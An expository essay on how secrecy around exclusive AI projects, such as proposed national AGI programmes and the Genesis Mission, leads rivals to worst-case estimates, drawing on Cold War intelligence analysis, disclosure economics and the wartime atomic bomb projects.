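# Secrecy of exclusive AI projects and rivals' worst-case inferences

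## What closed AI projects hide and from whom

In an exclusive AI project, one state or company controls development and keeps the technology to itself. A closed project is an exclusive project that also hides its progress, methods or aims from outsiders. Exclusive projects are often closed, but they need not be. For example, a company can refuse to hand over a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) while selling access to the model and publishing its test scores. Competitors of a closed project have to estimate its progress from intelligence reports, purchases, job advertisements and rumour, and then use that estimate to decide how fast to go.

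Governments made many such estimates in the nuclear age, some of them badly wrong. The problem has returned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), some analysts believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, and this belief could set off an intense competition between the United States and China.

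### Four things a project can hide

A developer can conceal that a project exists, how capable it is, what it is for, and where it is vulnerable.

A whole AI programme is hard to hide, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity, and every supplier knows about part of the project. A well-known laboratory can much more easily hide the existence of a single model or training method.

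Rivals struggle to judge a closed project's capability partly because AI capability is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of it are imprecise and often off target. A visitor to a data centre sees racks of chips and learns next to nothing about the model running on them. The developer's own staff may misjudge the model too, so some of what rivals do not know about its capability is unknown to everyone rather than kept secret.

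A project's purpose can stay uncertain even when its technology is public. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, yet Americans who study China disagree about what its government wants from AI. Jacob Helberg, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told Reuters in November 2024 that China was "racing towards AGI" (story carried by ThePrint). Chan (2026) testified to a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI and want to exploit AI as a general-purpose technology. Rendall and colleagues similarly write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Examining the models more closely would not settle the disagreement, because the same system can serve either goal.

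Information about a project's vulnerabilities includes where the weights are stored, which employees could copy them, and whether an attack on the power supply would stop a training run. A rival could use this information to rob or sabotage the project, whereas learning how capable the project is would only give the rival a better estimate. So even a developer with nothing embarrassing to hide has good reason to keep its vulnerabilities secret from outsiders, including friendly inspectors.

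Secrecy in the strict sense means that someone knows a fact and works to keep others from learning it. Under opacity, others already know the fact but the government declines to confirm it, as Israel does with its nuclear weapons. Deception plants a false belief, which can make a project look stronger or weaker than it is. Much of what looks like secrecy is only lack of publicity. For example, a data centre's building permit may be on file in a county office where no foreign analyst has asked to see it. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside. An analyst who finds no trace of a project cannot tell whether it is well hidden, does not exist, or appears in public records that nobody has checked.

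### Race pressure and the security dilemma

Race pressure is the incentive to go faster, spend more or take more risk because a rival may get there first. It depends on how close a developer believes its rival is. A developer can take another month for safety tests if it thinks its rival is two years behind, but may skip them if it thinks the gap is three weeks, whether or not it is right. This is why Rendall and colleagues fear a race to the bottom on safety that could end with people losing control of the systems they were racing to build. Race pressure does not require secrecy, since two companies with full view of each other's work would still hurry if they were level and the prize was large enough.

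The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for the process by which two sides that want only to be safe make each other less safe. One side takes a precaution. The other cannot be sure that it is only a precaution, so it takes one of its own, which the first side reads as proof of the hostility it feared. Suppose a laboratory moves its best model to a guarded site and stops publishing, purely because it fears theft. A foreign government would see the same behavior if the laboratory were about to pull ahead and wanted nobody to react in time.

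Rendall and colleagues think the dilemma could be severe for AI, because AI systems may speed up their own development, and a small lead could then grow large very quickly. The severity depends on how much advantage a lead would give, which they report is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent, and other writers expect espionage to erase any advantage before long. If either view is right, a rival has less reason to fear progress it cannot see. The dilemma also doesn't describe every rivalry, because if one side does intend to dominate, the other is right to fear it.

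### Why developers close up, and against whom

The most obvious reason to close a project is to keep a lead. A published method helps competitors as much as it helps its inventor, and a rival that does not know it is behind has no reason to speed up. A developer that hides its progress for the second reason is betting that secrecy keeps rivals calm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that secrecy frightens them.

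Fear of theft is another reason for secrecy, and it has recently been prominent in Washington. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses at a House hearing in June 2026 argued that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This extraction is usually done by distillation, in which a developer puts large numbers of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation requires only access to a product on sale, so a company cannot stop it by guarding its research and has to limit who uses the model or withhold it altogether. If the committee is right, Chinese models make China's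 independent ability look greater than it is. But the committee was also arguing for penalties on extraction and for an American alternative to Chinese models, so its claim that extraction accounts for "much" of China's progress calls for some caution.

A developer may also keep a model from the public because strangers could misuse it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) lists biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure among the harms that experts fear from widely available AI. These risks are no reason to hide how capable the model is, and may be a reason to announce it. But leaders who expect regulators, protesters or a hostile state to stop their project will want to hide its purpose and perhaps its existence, both at home and abroad.

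The public, allies and the rival are therefore separate audiences, and a government can keep a secret from one while failing to keep it from another. In 1969 and 1970 American officials concealed the bombing of Cambodia from voters and most of Congress, but the North Vietnamese forces being bombed knew about it. Officials also hid the Manhattan Project from the American public while Soviet agents reported on it from inside. An American AI project would have to tell allies something because it would depend on them for parts (a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan), but every ally that knows a secret gives the rival another place to steal it from. Race pressure between states depends most directly on what the rival knows, so a project hidden only from its own country's citizens may do other kinds of harm, but it does not leave the rival guessing.

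### Proposals for a national project

The best-known proposal for a national AGI project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), on which Helberg sat. Congress created the USCC in 2000 to report on the security implications of economic relations with China. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

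Under the recommendation, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would fund them. The secretary of defense would also give AI goods a "DX rating", the top grade in a system that requires suppliers to fill certain government orders before all others.

The recommendation does not address secrecy. It also does not specify whether the government would own the result or stop the companies from selling it, so even whether the project would be exclusive can only be guessed from the word "Manhattan". Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He cited both the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as precedents, but they differed greatly in secrecy, since NASA showed its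 moon launches on live television. The DX rating would make the existence of a project hard to hide, because suppliers have to see the rating on an order before they can give it priority. The project would most likely be publicly known, while the companies kept its capability and methods secret and the government classified some of that information.

Two years later, writers on the subject still treat it as a proposal. In autumn 2026, Gibbons cited it as a sign of how Washington talks about AI, as did Rendall and colleagues. Its backers have not lost influence. Randall Schriver was chair of the USCC and Kuiken was vice chair when it released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) in November, which has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology from chips to model weights.

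President Trump's Genesis Mission adopted the Manhattan Project comparison but applied it to a different goal. The order he signed on November 24, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition and places it within a race for global technology dominance. The order requires the Department of Energy to build a platform for using AI in science, with supercomputers, federal research data, models trained for particular sciences, and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It does not mention AGI. The stated aim, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

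The project's rules keep it partly closed. The energy secretary must follow classification requirements, vet the platform's users and hold outside collaborators to export controls. But he must also set up partnerships with outside organisations and report every year on publications and student researchers' participation. The president's science adviser is to look for opportunities to work with other countries.

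In practice the Genesis Mission has been rather public. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July 2026, across 278 projects. Companies made up the largest group in those first project teams, ahead of universities and national laboratories, as *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October. By then more than a dozen agencies had joined, and 11 partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. The same day, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) listed 12 further awards, worth $159 million, with the leader and purpose of each project. For example, Commonwealth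 Fusion Systems will build a computer model of a fusion device, and MIT will speed up calculations in particle physics. The awards brought the first-year total to 297 projects.

A foreign analyst can learn much of what Genesis is doing from press releases, but may not believe them. The announcement repeatedly uses the phrase "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI of every kind, which President Trump ordered agencies to use in September 2026. The phrase sounds like what the Commission wanted to race for. The 2025 order also brings national security sites into the mission, and outsiders cannot inspect any classified work there. Someone in Beijing inclined to suspect a hidden AGI programme could cite the phrase and the secrecy as evidence, though nothing in the published awards supports the suspicion.

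The White House has also suggested closer ties with the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that in June 2026 Trump was open to partial government ownership of them. A shareholding would not by itself give the state exclusive control of the technology.

The closed AI work that outsiders know most about belongs to companies, which keep their strongest models unreleased and many of their training methods secret. A 2026 policy essay, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argues for transparency on the grounds that these firms know more than everyone else about the causes of AI progress, such as better data, better algorithms or sheer size. Corporate secrecy is limited because a company must eventually sell something, and each product shows its rivals roughly how good its models were some months earlier. A government that paid for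 the work itself could show nothing for years and could prosecute employees who talked.

### Two claims to test

Critics of closed AI projects often argue that secrecy leads rivals to assume a project is further along, or more dangerous, than the evidence warrants, and conclude that transparency would calm the race. Researchers can test the first claim fairly directly by comparing what governments believed about hidden programmes with what those programmes turned out to be. Transparency would calm a rival only if the truth were less alarming than the rival's guess and the rival believed it. A developer that revealed a real lead might alarm its rival more than any rumour had.

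Both sides can find support in the origins of the Commission's proposal. Kuiken told Axios that he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to discover it. This is a worst-case inference, which means acting as if a hidden rival is nearly as dangerous as the evidence allows, and it helped produce a call to race. But Axios also asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had startled the American industry a few weeks before with a new model whose weights it had put online for anyone to download. Schriver answered that the timing of this disclosure of Chinese capabilities was helpful, because the administration was considering tighter export controls.

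## Why rivals that cannot see assume the worst

Kuiken urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time. That assumption rests on more than ignorance, because someone who cannot see into a closed project might guess too low as easily as too high. To expect high guesses, we need further premises about the consequences of mistakes, what outsiders can observe, what silence means and who makes the estimates.

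### The cost of guessing low

Underestimating a rival often seems more dangerous than overestimating it, because a government that guesses too low may lose a war, while one that guesses too high wastes money. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of CIA analysis, Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on such estimates himself, describes this as the usual attitude of American analysts in the Cold War. They thought an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would only mean "over insurance".

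Secrecy can lead a government to prepare for a larger rival lead than it expects, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a government believes that a rival's lead in AI is normally distributed with a mean of 6 months, and that each month of underestimation does nine times as much harm as a month of overestimation. The government has to choose a planning figure, which is the lead it prepares for. Preparing for one more month helps if the true lead exceeds the current figure and is wasted otherwise. The government should therefore keep adding months until there is only a 10% chance that the true lead is larger, because a 10% chance of avoiding nine units of harm then balances a 90% chance of causing one. This point is the 90th percentile, which in a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

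The standard deviation measures how unsure the government is, and secrecy increases it. The table gives the planning figure, in months of rival lead, for a fairly open project (standard deviation of 3 months) and a closed one (9 months).

| Relative costs | Fairly open project | Closed project |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating costs nine times as much | 9.8 | 17.5 |
| Equal costs | 6 | 6 |
| Overestimating costs nine times as much | 2.2 | −5.5 |

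In the top row, secrecy raises the planning figure from 9.8 to 17.5 months without changing the mean. A government that prepares for a 17.5-month lead still has a best estimate of 6 months, and sees about a one in four chance that its rival is behind.

As the other rows show, secrecy makes no difference to the planning figure if both mistakes are equally harmful, and lowers it if overestimating is the more harmful mistake. There are good reasons to doubt that overestimating does little harm. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005) points out that measures designed for the worst case may fail or do serious harm against a lesser threat. The Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* argues that states have often started risky or unnecessary wars to remove exaggerated dangers, though Cato has long campaigned for a more restrained American foreign policy. And if an AI developer that overestimates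 its rival skips tests that would have caught a catastrophic fault, the nine-to-one ratio could be reversed.

### Error, prudence and threat inflation

People who complain about exaggerated threats often run together honest mistakes, cautious planning and claims that the evidence never supported.

An honest error is an estimate that the evidence reasonably supported but that turned out wrong. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) compares it to looking at a ball with one eye. A nearby golf ball and a distant basketball can make the same image on the retina, and nobody would accuse an observer who picked the wrong one of distorting the evidence. He adds that a view later proved wrong may have had at least as much evidence behind it as the correct one. Honest errors can go in either direction. Garthoff reports that American estimates of Soviet military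 manpower stayed between 4 and 4.5 million through the early and mid-1950s, while the true number rose to nearly 6 million and fell back to around 4 million.

Planning for a figure above the best estimate is not a mistake, as long as everyone remembers that it is not the best estimate. According to Garthoff, American analysts sometimes blurred the difference. Policymakers were supposed to decide whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, but intelligence officers sometimes made that decision for them by shifting their estimates toward the worst plausible case. If policymakers then add their own safety margin, the estimate is hedged twice. In the example above, a government that mistook 17.5 months for the best estimate, and kept the same uncertainty and costs, would prepare for a lead of 29 months.

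Threat inflation here means estimating a threat to be greater than the available evidence warrants. Many scholars define it more narrowly, by motive. In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall call it an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify", although some contributors to the same book find that definition imperfect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise distinguishes exaggerating a threat beyond its perceived size in order to persuade from misperception and from fear that spreads without anyone's manipulation. But outsiders can rarely prove a motive, and they can more easily compare a claim with the evidence behind it.

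Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers four signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution:

- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- They take the worst case on a whole series of questions that have little to do with one another.
- They hold reassuring intelligence to a stricter standard than alarming intelligence.
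- They rest on circular reasoning.

Kaufmann finds all four in the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. For example, officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions. They also portrayed him as a madman who could not be deterred, although an intelligence estimate of October 2002 had judged him unlikely to attack the United States with such weapons unprovoked. Kaufmann blames top officials and clears the intelligence agencies, but intelligence errors and threat inflation can occur in the same case and reinforce each other. He is too kind to the agencies, since the same estimate wrongly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

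Secrecy makes Kaufmann's first sign harder to apply. The less anyone knows about a project, the more claims about it a disinterested expert has to accept as plausible. A claim that would be an obvious exaggeration about an open laboratory may count as a reasonable worry about a closed one.

### Capabilities and intentions

Worst-case reasoning usually starts from what a rival could do, because a government can change its mind in a day but needs years to build forces. Garthoff writes that American intelligence devoted nearly all its effort to Soviet capabilities during the Cold War. Two commentators on his paper thought this sensible. Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued that forces are easier to observe than intentions, and Douglas MacEachin, who had run the CIA's analytical branch, called trying to assess Soviet intentions the biggest trap in the whole process.

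Analysts cannot ignore intentions, though, when they forecast. Garthoff finds that from the early 1960s American estimates of existing Soviet forces were generally accurate and that the overestimates concerned future forces. Predicting how many missiles a country will have in five years requires an assumption about how many it wants. Analysts who refuse to guess may assume the country will build as many as it can, an assumption that helped produce the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s. It is also unclear how much leaders judge rivals by their weapons. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo observes that American analysts argued about Soviet capabilities throughout the Cold War, yet scholars have seldom examined how much those calculations influenced political decisions.

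Outsiders cannot see what a closed AI project is capable of, so they tend to fall back on what they already believe about the rival. According to Jervis, decision-makers fit new information into their existing theories, and they do so more when the information is more ambiguous. Secrecy therefore strengthens prior opinions of any kind, and a government convinced that its rival is backward will also find support for that view in scraps of evidence. In Jervis's example from the 1930s, Churchill and Chamberlain, only one of whom was right, each fitted Hitler's moves into a view he already held.

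Still, Jervis's eighth hypothesis is that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He gives several causes: some officials think it is their job to be suspicious, leaders feel they are playing safe by assuming hostility in doubtful cases, and people who do not feel threatening find it hard to believe that anyone fears them. He bases the hypothesis on an impression that history contains more false alarms than cases of leaders lulled by an aggressor, and he offers no count. The hypothesis also covers only hostility, and a government can be certain that its rival is hostile and still think it incompetent.

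### What silence proves

A rival may treat silence as evidence, reasoning that a project with nothing alarming to hide would let outsiders inspect it. Economists have worked out when this reasoning holds. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If he announces "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number.

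This result is called "unraveling". Sellers with the fullest boxes have the most to gain from speaking, and once they do, buyers think less of those who stay silent. The next best sellers then have a reason to speak, and so on down. A seller has to disclose even mediocre or bad news so that people do not suspect something worse (Harbaugh and To, 2005). Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

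The argument holds only if the seller can easily prove his claims, buyers know that he is withholding something, and he always gains by looking better. It sometimes fails even in ordinary markets. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites a study by Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and another study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings.

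Military competition violates the conditions for unraveling more thoroughly, partly because it is unclear which news is bad. A seller always wants buyers to think well of the apples, but a government may want to look strong to deter an attack, or harmless to avoid provoking one. If observers think it wants to look strong, unraveling implies that silence means weakness. Lindsey notes in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015) that the usual models of crisis bargaining lead to this conclusion once strong states can prove their strength. Silence suggests hidden strength only if observers already believe that the silent side wants to look weak. Investors might therefore take a laboratory's silence as a sign that it has no breakthrough, while a foreign government takes the same silence as a sign that it has one.

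Strong states also have reasons to keep quiet. *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, an International Security podcast episode, explains that an opponent who learns of a secret capability may fix the weakness it exploits and so eliminate the capability. A state may also want the advantage of surprise. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* discusses the autumn of 1950, when American leaders were deciding whether to advance into North Korea and the main uncertainty was what China would do. China sent its troops in secretly.

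Weak states conceal their weakness for similar reasons. Lindsey gives the example of the Allies in 1943, who had no realistic alternative to invading Sicily. They pretended to have a large army in the eastern Mediterranean ready to attack Greece, and the Germans moved some of their forces away from Sicily. In Lindsey's mathematical model, a state can freely prove what military options it has, yet both strong and weak states may prefer to say nothing, because an uninformed opponent may prepare for the wrong attack. They stay silent when the advantage in battle is worth more than the concessions they could win by revealing the truth, so their opponent learns little about their strength from their silence. War can also break out because a state overestimates its enemy and guards against attacks the enemy cannot make, which leaves it less able to defend against the attacks the enemy can make.

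A side can sometimes prove its strength without hurting itself. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, the Union commander John Wilder refused to surrender the town of Munfordville to Confederate forces that he suspected of bluffing. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count their guns, and he surrendered. Showing him the guns did them no harm, because he was too badly outnumbered to use what he learned. An AI developer that has to reveal a training method to prove what its model can do is in a much worse position, because its rival can copy the method.

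Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) show in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* that states may create secrets even if they start with none. In their models, two states with no private information invest in arms, then bargain, and fight if the bargaining fails. Both have an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much they have armed, even though the uncertainty creates a risk of war. Intuitively, no predictable level of armament is stable. If a rival were sure that a state had armed heavily, it would offer a generous settlement, and the state could save money by secretly arming less and still get the same offer. But if the rival expected the state to arm less, it would offer less, and arming would become worthwhile again.

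On this account, secrecy about arms is normal for a state that wants neither war nor conquest, and a rival that takes it as a sign of aggression is making a mistake. Lindsey reports that when Meirowitz and Sartori let states reveal their forces perfectly, the result is peace. His own model gives less reason for optimism, because a state in it can reveal everything and chooses not to. The results differ partly because, in Lindsey's model, knowing a state's strategy helps its opponent defeat it.

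### Who makes the estimates

Organisations that estimate threats may benefit if those threats are large. Garthoff notes that the American armed services took a keen interest in estimates that bore on their own programmes, and he gives an example from 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his armed forces had 3,624,000 men, while the current American estimate was 4,325,000. The director of the CIA ordered a review. Each American service submitted a figure for its Soviet counterpart, and the total was higher than the existing estimate. CIA analysts then asked the services to justify their numbers in detail, which in many cases they could not do, and Khrushchev's figure was accepted in the new estimate as "substantially correct". His announcement did not convince anyone by itself, but it gave the analysts a specific claim to check.

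Self-interest does not always push estimates up, because agencies have different interests. In the missile gap dispute, Air Force intelligence gave the highest figures for Soviet long-range missiles, while the Army and Navy, which would have gained much less from a bigger American missile force, gave far lower ones. Betts thought that CIA analysts rarely slanted estimates deliberately to please policymakers and were more often biased without knowing it. Professional training may be enough to cause such unconscious bias. Jervis cites an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, though he cautions that nobody can tell which group saw them more accurately. Garthoff's overall record gives the self-interest argument some support, since the CIA, which had no forces of its own to equip, was almost always closer to the truth than the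 military agencies.

Analysts may also assume that a rival wants what they would want in its place. This habit, known as mirror-imaging, can make estimates too high or too low. American analysts cared most about attacks on the United States, so in 1954 they expected the Soviet Union to build 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 to refuel its bombers on the way there. The Soviets acquired about 70. For the same reason, the analysts underrated Soviet interest in targets in Europe and Asia. They estimated that the Soviets would need 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the force reached 709.

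Hawkish critics blamed mirror-imaging for estimates that were too low. In 1976 the CIA gave the data behind its estimates to a group of outside experts known as Team B. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), their task was to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the official estimates held. They concluded that the CIA had projected American ideas about nuclear war onto leaders who did not share them. Garthoff thinks Team B's picture of a Soviet Union bent on victory was badly wrong. But Steven Rosen, another commentator on his paper, defended the exercise for forcing analysts to consider that Soviet leaders thought differently. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers have other priorities, American analysts may be making the same kind of mistake when they assume that China must be racing to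 AGI because American companies are.

### When both sides hedge

High planning figures may be rational for each government and still leave all of them worse off. Jervis recognised that leaders do not necessarily serve their own goals by correcting for their suspicions. They have to weigh the likelihood and harm of an unnecessary arms race against those of trusting a state that turns out to be hostile, and may reasonably fear misplaced trust more.

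The planning example also applies to two developers that are exactly level. Each believes the other's lead has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 9 months, and each thinks underestimating that lead is nine times as harmful as overestimating it. Neither has miscalculated, yet both will prepare to be 11.5 months behind, which cannot be true of both. If both hurry to close the gap, each will face a faster and perhaps more reckless rival. With a standard deviation of 3 months, they would prepare to be only 3.8 months behind.

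A planner could allow for this reaction by counting it as a harm of overestimating. If that made overestimating three times as harmful, the nine-to-one ratio would fall to three to one, and the planning figure in the original example would drop from 17.5 months to 12.1. Garthoff found that American estimators treated Soviet plans as given and rarely considered that the Soviets were partly responding to what the United States did. Jervis suggests this is because people usually attribute another state's unwelcome actions to its internal politics or character, and overlook their own part in provoking them. A planner who makes this mistake will treat a rival's acceleration as proof that the high estimate was right all along. Even if the planner avoids it, lowering one side's figure does nothing to make the other side lower its own.

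How much this matters depends on whether governments act on the estimates. Garthoff judges that the United States generally overstated the Soviet threat throughout the Cold War, and the limited evidence suggests that Soviet intelligence exaggerated Western hostility as well. But he writes that the effect on American policy is hard to assess, and that the United States generally did not tailor its forces to match Soviet ones. MacEachin doubted that the CIA's military intelligence had much overall influence on policy. If they are right, both sides would have built some of their weapons even with accurate estimates.

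## Silence, fear and espionage in the atomic bomb projects

During the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all studied the atomic bomb in secret, and people in each country had to guess what the others were doing. Historians can now check those guesses against captured papers, decoded cables and Soviet archives.

The science behind the bomb was public at first. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission frees more neutrons, those can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or, if it runs fast enough, a bomb.

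### The German lead that nobody could see

Allied physicists had good reasons to fear a German bomb. Fission had been discovered in Germany, and Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists had stayed there. Many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque. HistoryNet reports that the Germans quickly rebuilt a heavy water plant in occupied Norway after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and the only use anyone could think of for it was a uranium chain reaction. The New York Review of Books calls such hints "disquieting". But a country that collects heavy water may only be trying to build an experimental reactor, which is a long way from a bomb.

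The German army had taken over uranium research in September 1939. Plokhy recounts in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that Heisenberg calculated that December that a bomb would need hundreds of tons of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily. By the autumn of 1941 he no longer believed Germany could build one before the war ended. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans decided at the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. General Leslie Groves had taken command of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, in September 1942, so the Americans began their huge industrial effort at about the time the Germans decided against one.

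Secrecy alone does not explain American fear of a German bomb, because Americans worried far less about Japan. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a study of American atomic intelligence, finds that the United States made little effort to learn about Japanese atomic work. Its intelligence officers assumed that Japan lacked the uranium, the industry and enough qualified physicists, and they had seen no sign of Japanese interest in a bomb. Japan did have a small programme, led by a physicist who had trained with Niels Bohr and had better equipment than the Germans. American officials knew little about either country's research, so they relied on their opinion of its science. This fits Jervis's view that people keep their existing beliefs when the evidence is ambiguous.

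Some of the evidence about Germany was reassuring. By the summer of 1942, British intelligence knew from a senior Norwegian at the heavy water plant that it shipped only to a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested laboratory work. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Military History Now, 2018), a popular account, criticizes the Western Allies for not sharing such information with one another and suggests that sharing it might have prevented the atomic age. That claim is too strong, because the shipments could not rule out a second, better hidden project, and British experts had already concluded independently that a bomb was feasible. Preston (2017) argues more convincingly that uncertainty, combined with fear of the worst case, drove the Allies to spy on German research, obstruct it and try to build a bomb first.

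Groves eventually sent the Alsos mission to investigate the German project. It followed the Allied armies across Europe, with Colonel Boris Pash in command and Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists, in charge of the science. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several nuclear physicists at the university. The captured scientists would not talk, but Goudsmit found their papers and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one in any reasonable time. By the end of the war, the mission had captured most of the key German scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of research documents, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*.

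Fear of a German bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, but by the time anyone could rule one out, the project no longer depended on that fear. Houghton writes that Groves's organisation convinced American leaders that there would be no German bomb, yet the project continued. The government had already built the plants and was still at war with Japan, and Groves expected Congress to ask hard questions about the money. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, resigned once he learned that the Germans were not building one, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

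German scientists also had to guess. Heisenberg knew almost nothing about the American programme, and he overestimated it in 1939 and underestimated it in 1945. He later said that his government took up atomic research partly because it heard, as war broke out, that the American military was funding such work. Plokhy points out that Washington had allocated no money for a bomb by then. In 1941 Heisenberg worried that the Americans would drop one on Germany. But when he heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, as a prisoner in England, he did not believe it. In a secretly recorded conversation quoted in Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), he suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities.

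### How physicists stopped publishing

The campaign for secrecy began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, before fission was discovered. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces his efforts through letters and interviews. When Szilard proposed keeping fission research secret in early 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

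In March 1939 the Columbia group found that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had made the same discovery and published it. Szilard's friends cabled Paris to propose that authors send their papers to journals to establish who was first, and that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

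British physicists supported the plan, but Joliot refused. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and feared losing credit and research money to those who broke it. A mistaken American press release had also led his team to think that the main result was already public. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and a British physicist decided to warn his own government. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Open publication thus helped to start the competition, though later secrecy made it more frightening.

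When war came in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans continued. Szilard withheld his paper on reactors in February 1940, then persuaded a few others to withhold theirs. In June, two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed toward plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a bomb, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks he had imposed total censorship on American fission research, without government involvement.

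The ban kept at least one valuable result from Germany. Reactors of the kind these physicists were planning need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but Columbia's George Pegram persuaded him to withhold it. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water and never got enough of it. Germany's reliance on heavy water, which alarmed the Allies, was therefore partly a result of Allied secrecy, although Plokhy also mentions that Heisenberg had no access to pure graphite, the form of carbon he would have needed.

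### What Georgy Flerov noticed

The ban also left a gap in the journals. In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. During the war Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals no longer carried papers on fission, and he inferred that all three countries were developing nuclear weapons. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reports that he wrote to leading physicists and officials, who practically ignored him, and to Stalin in mid-1942.

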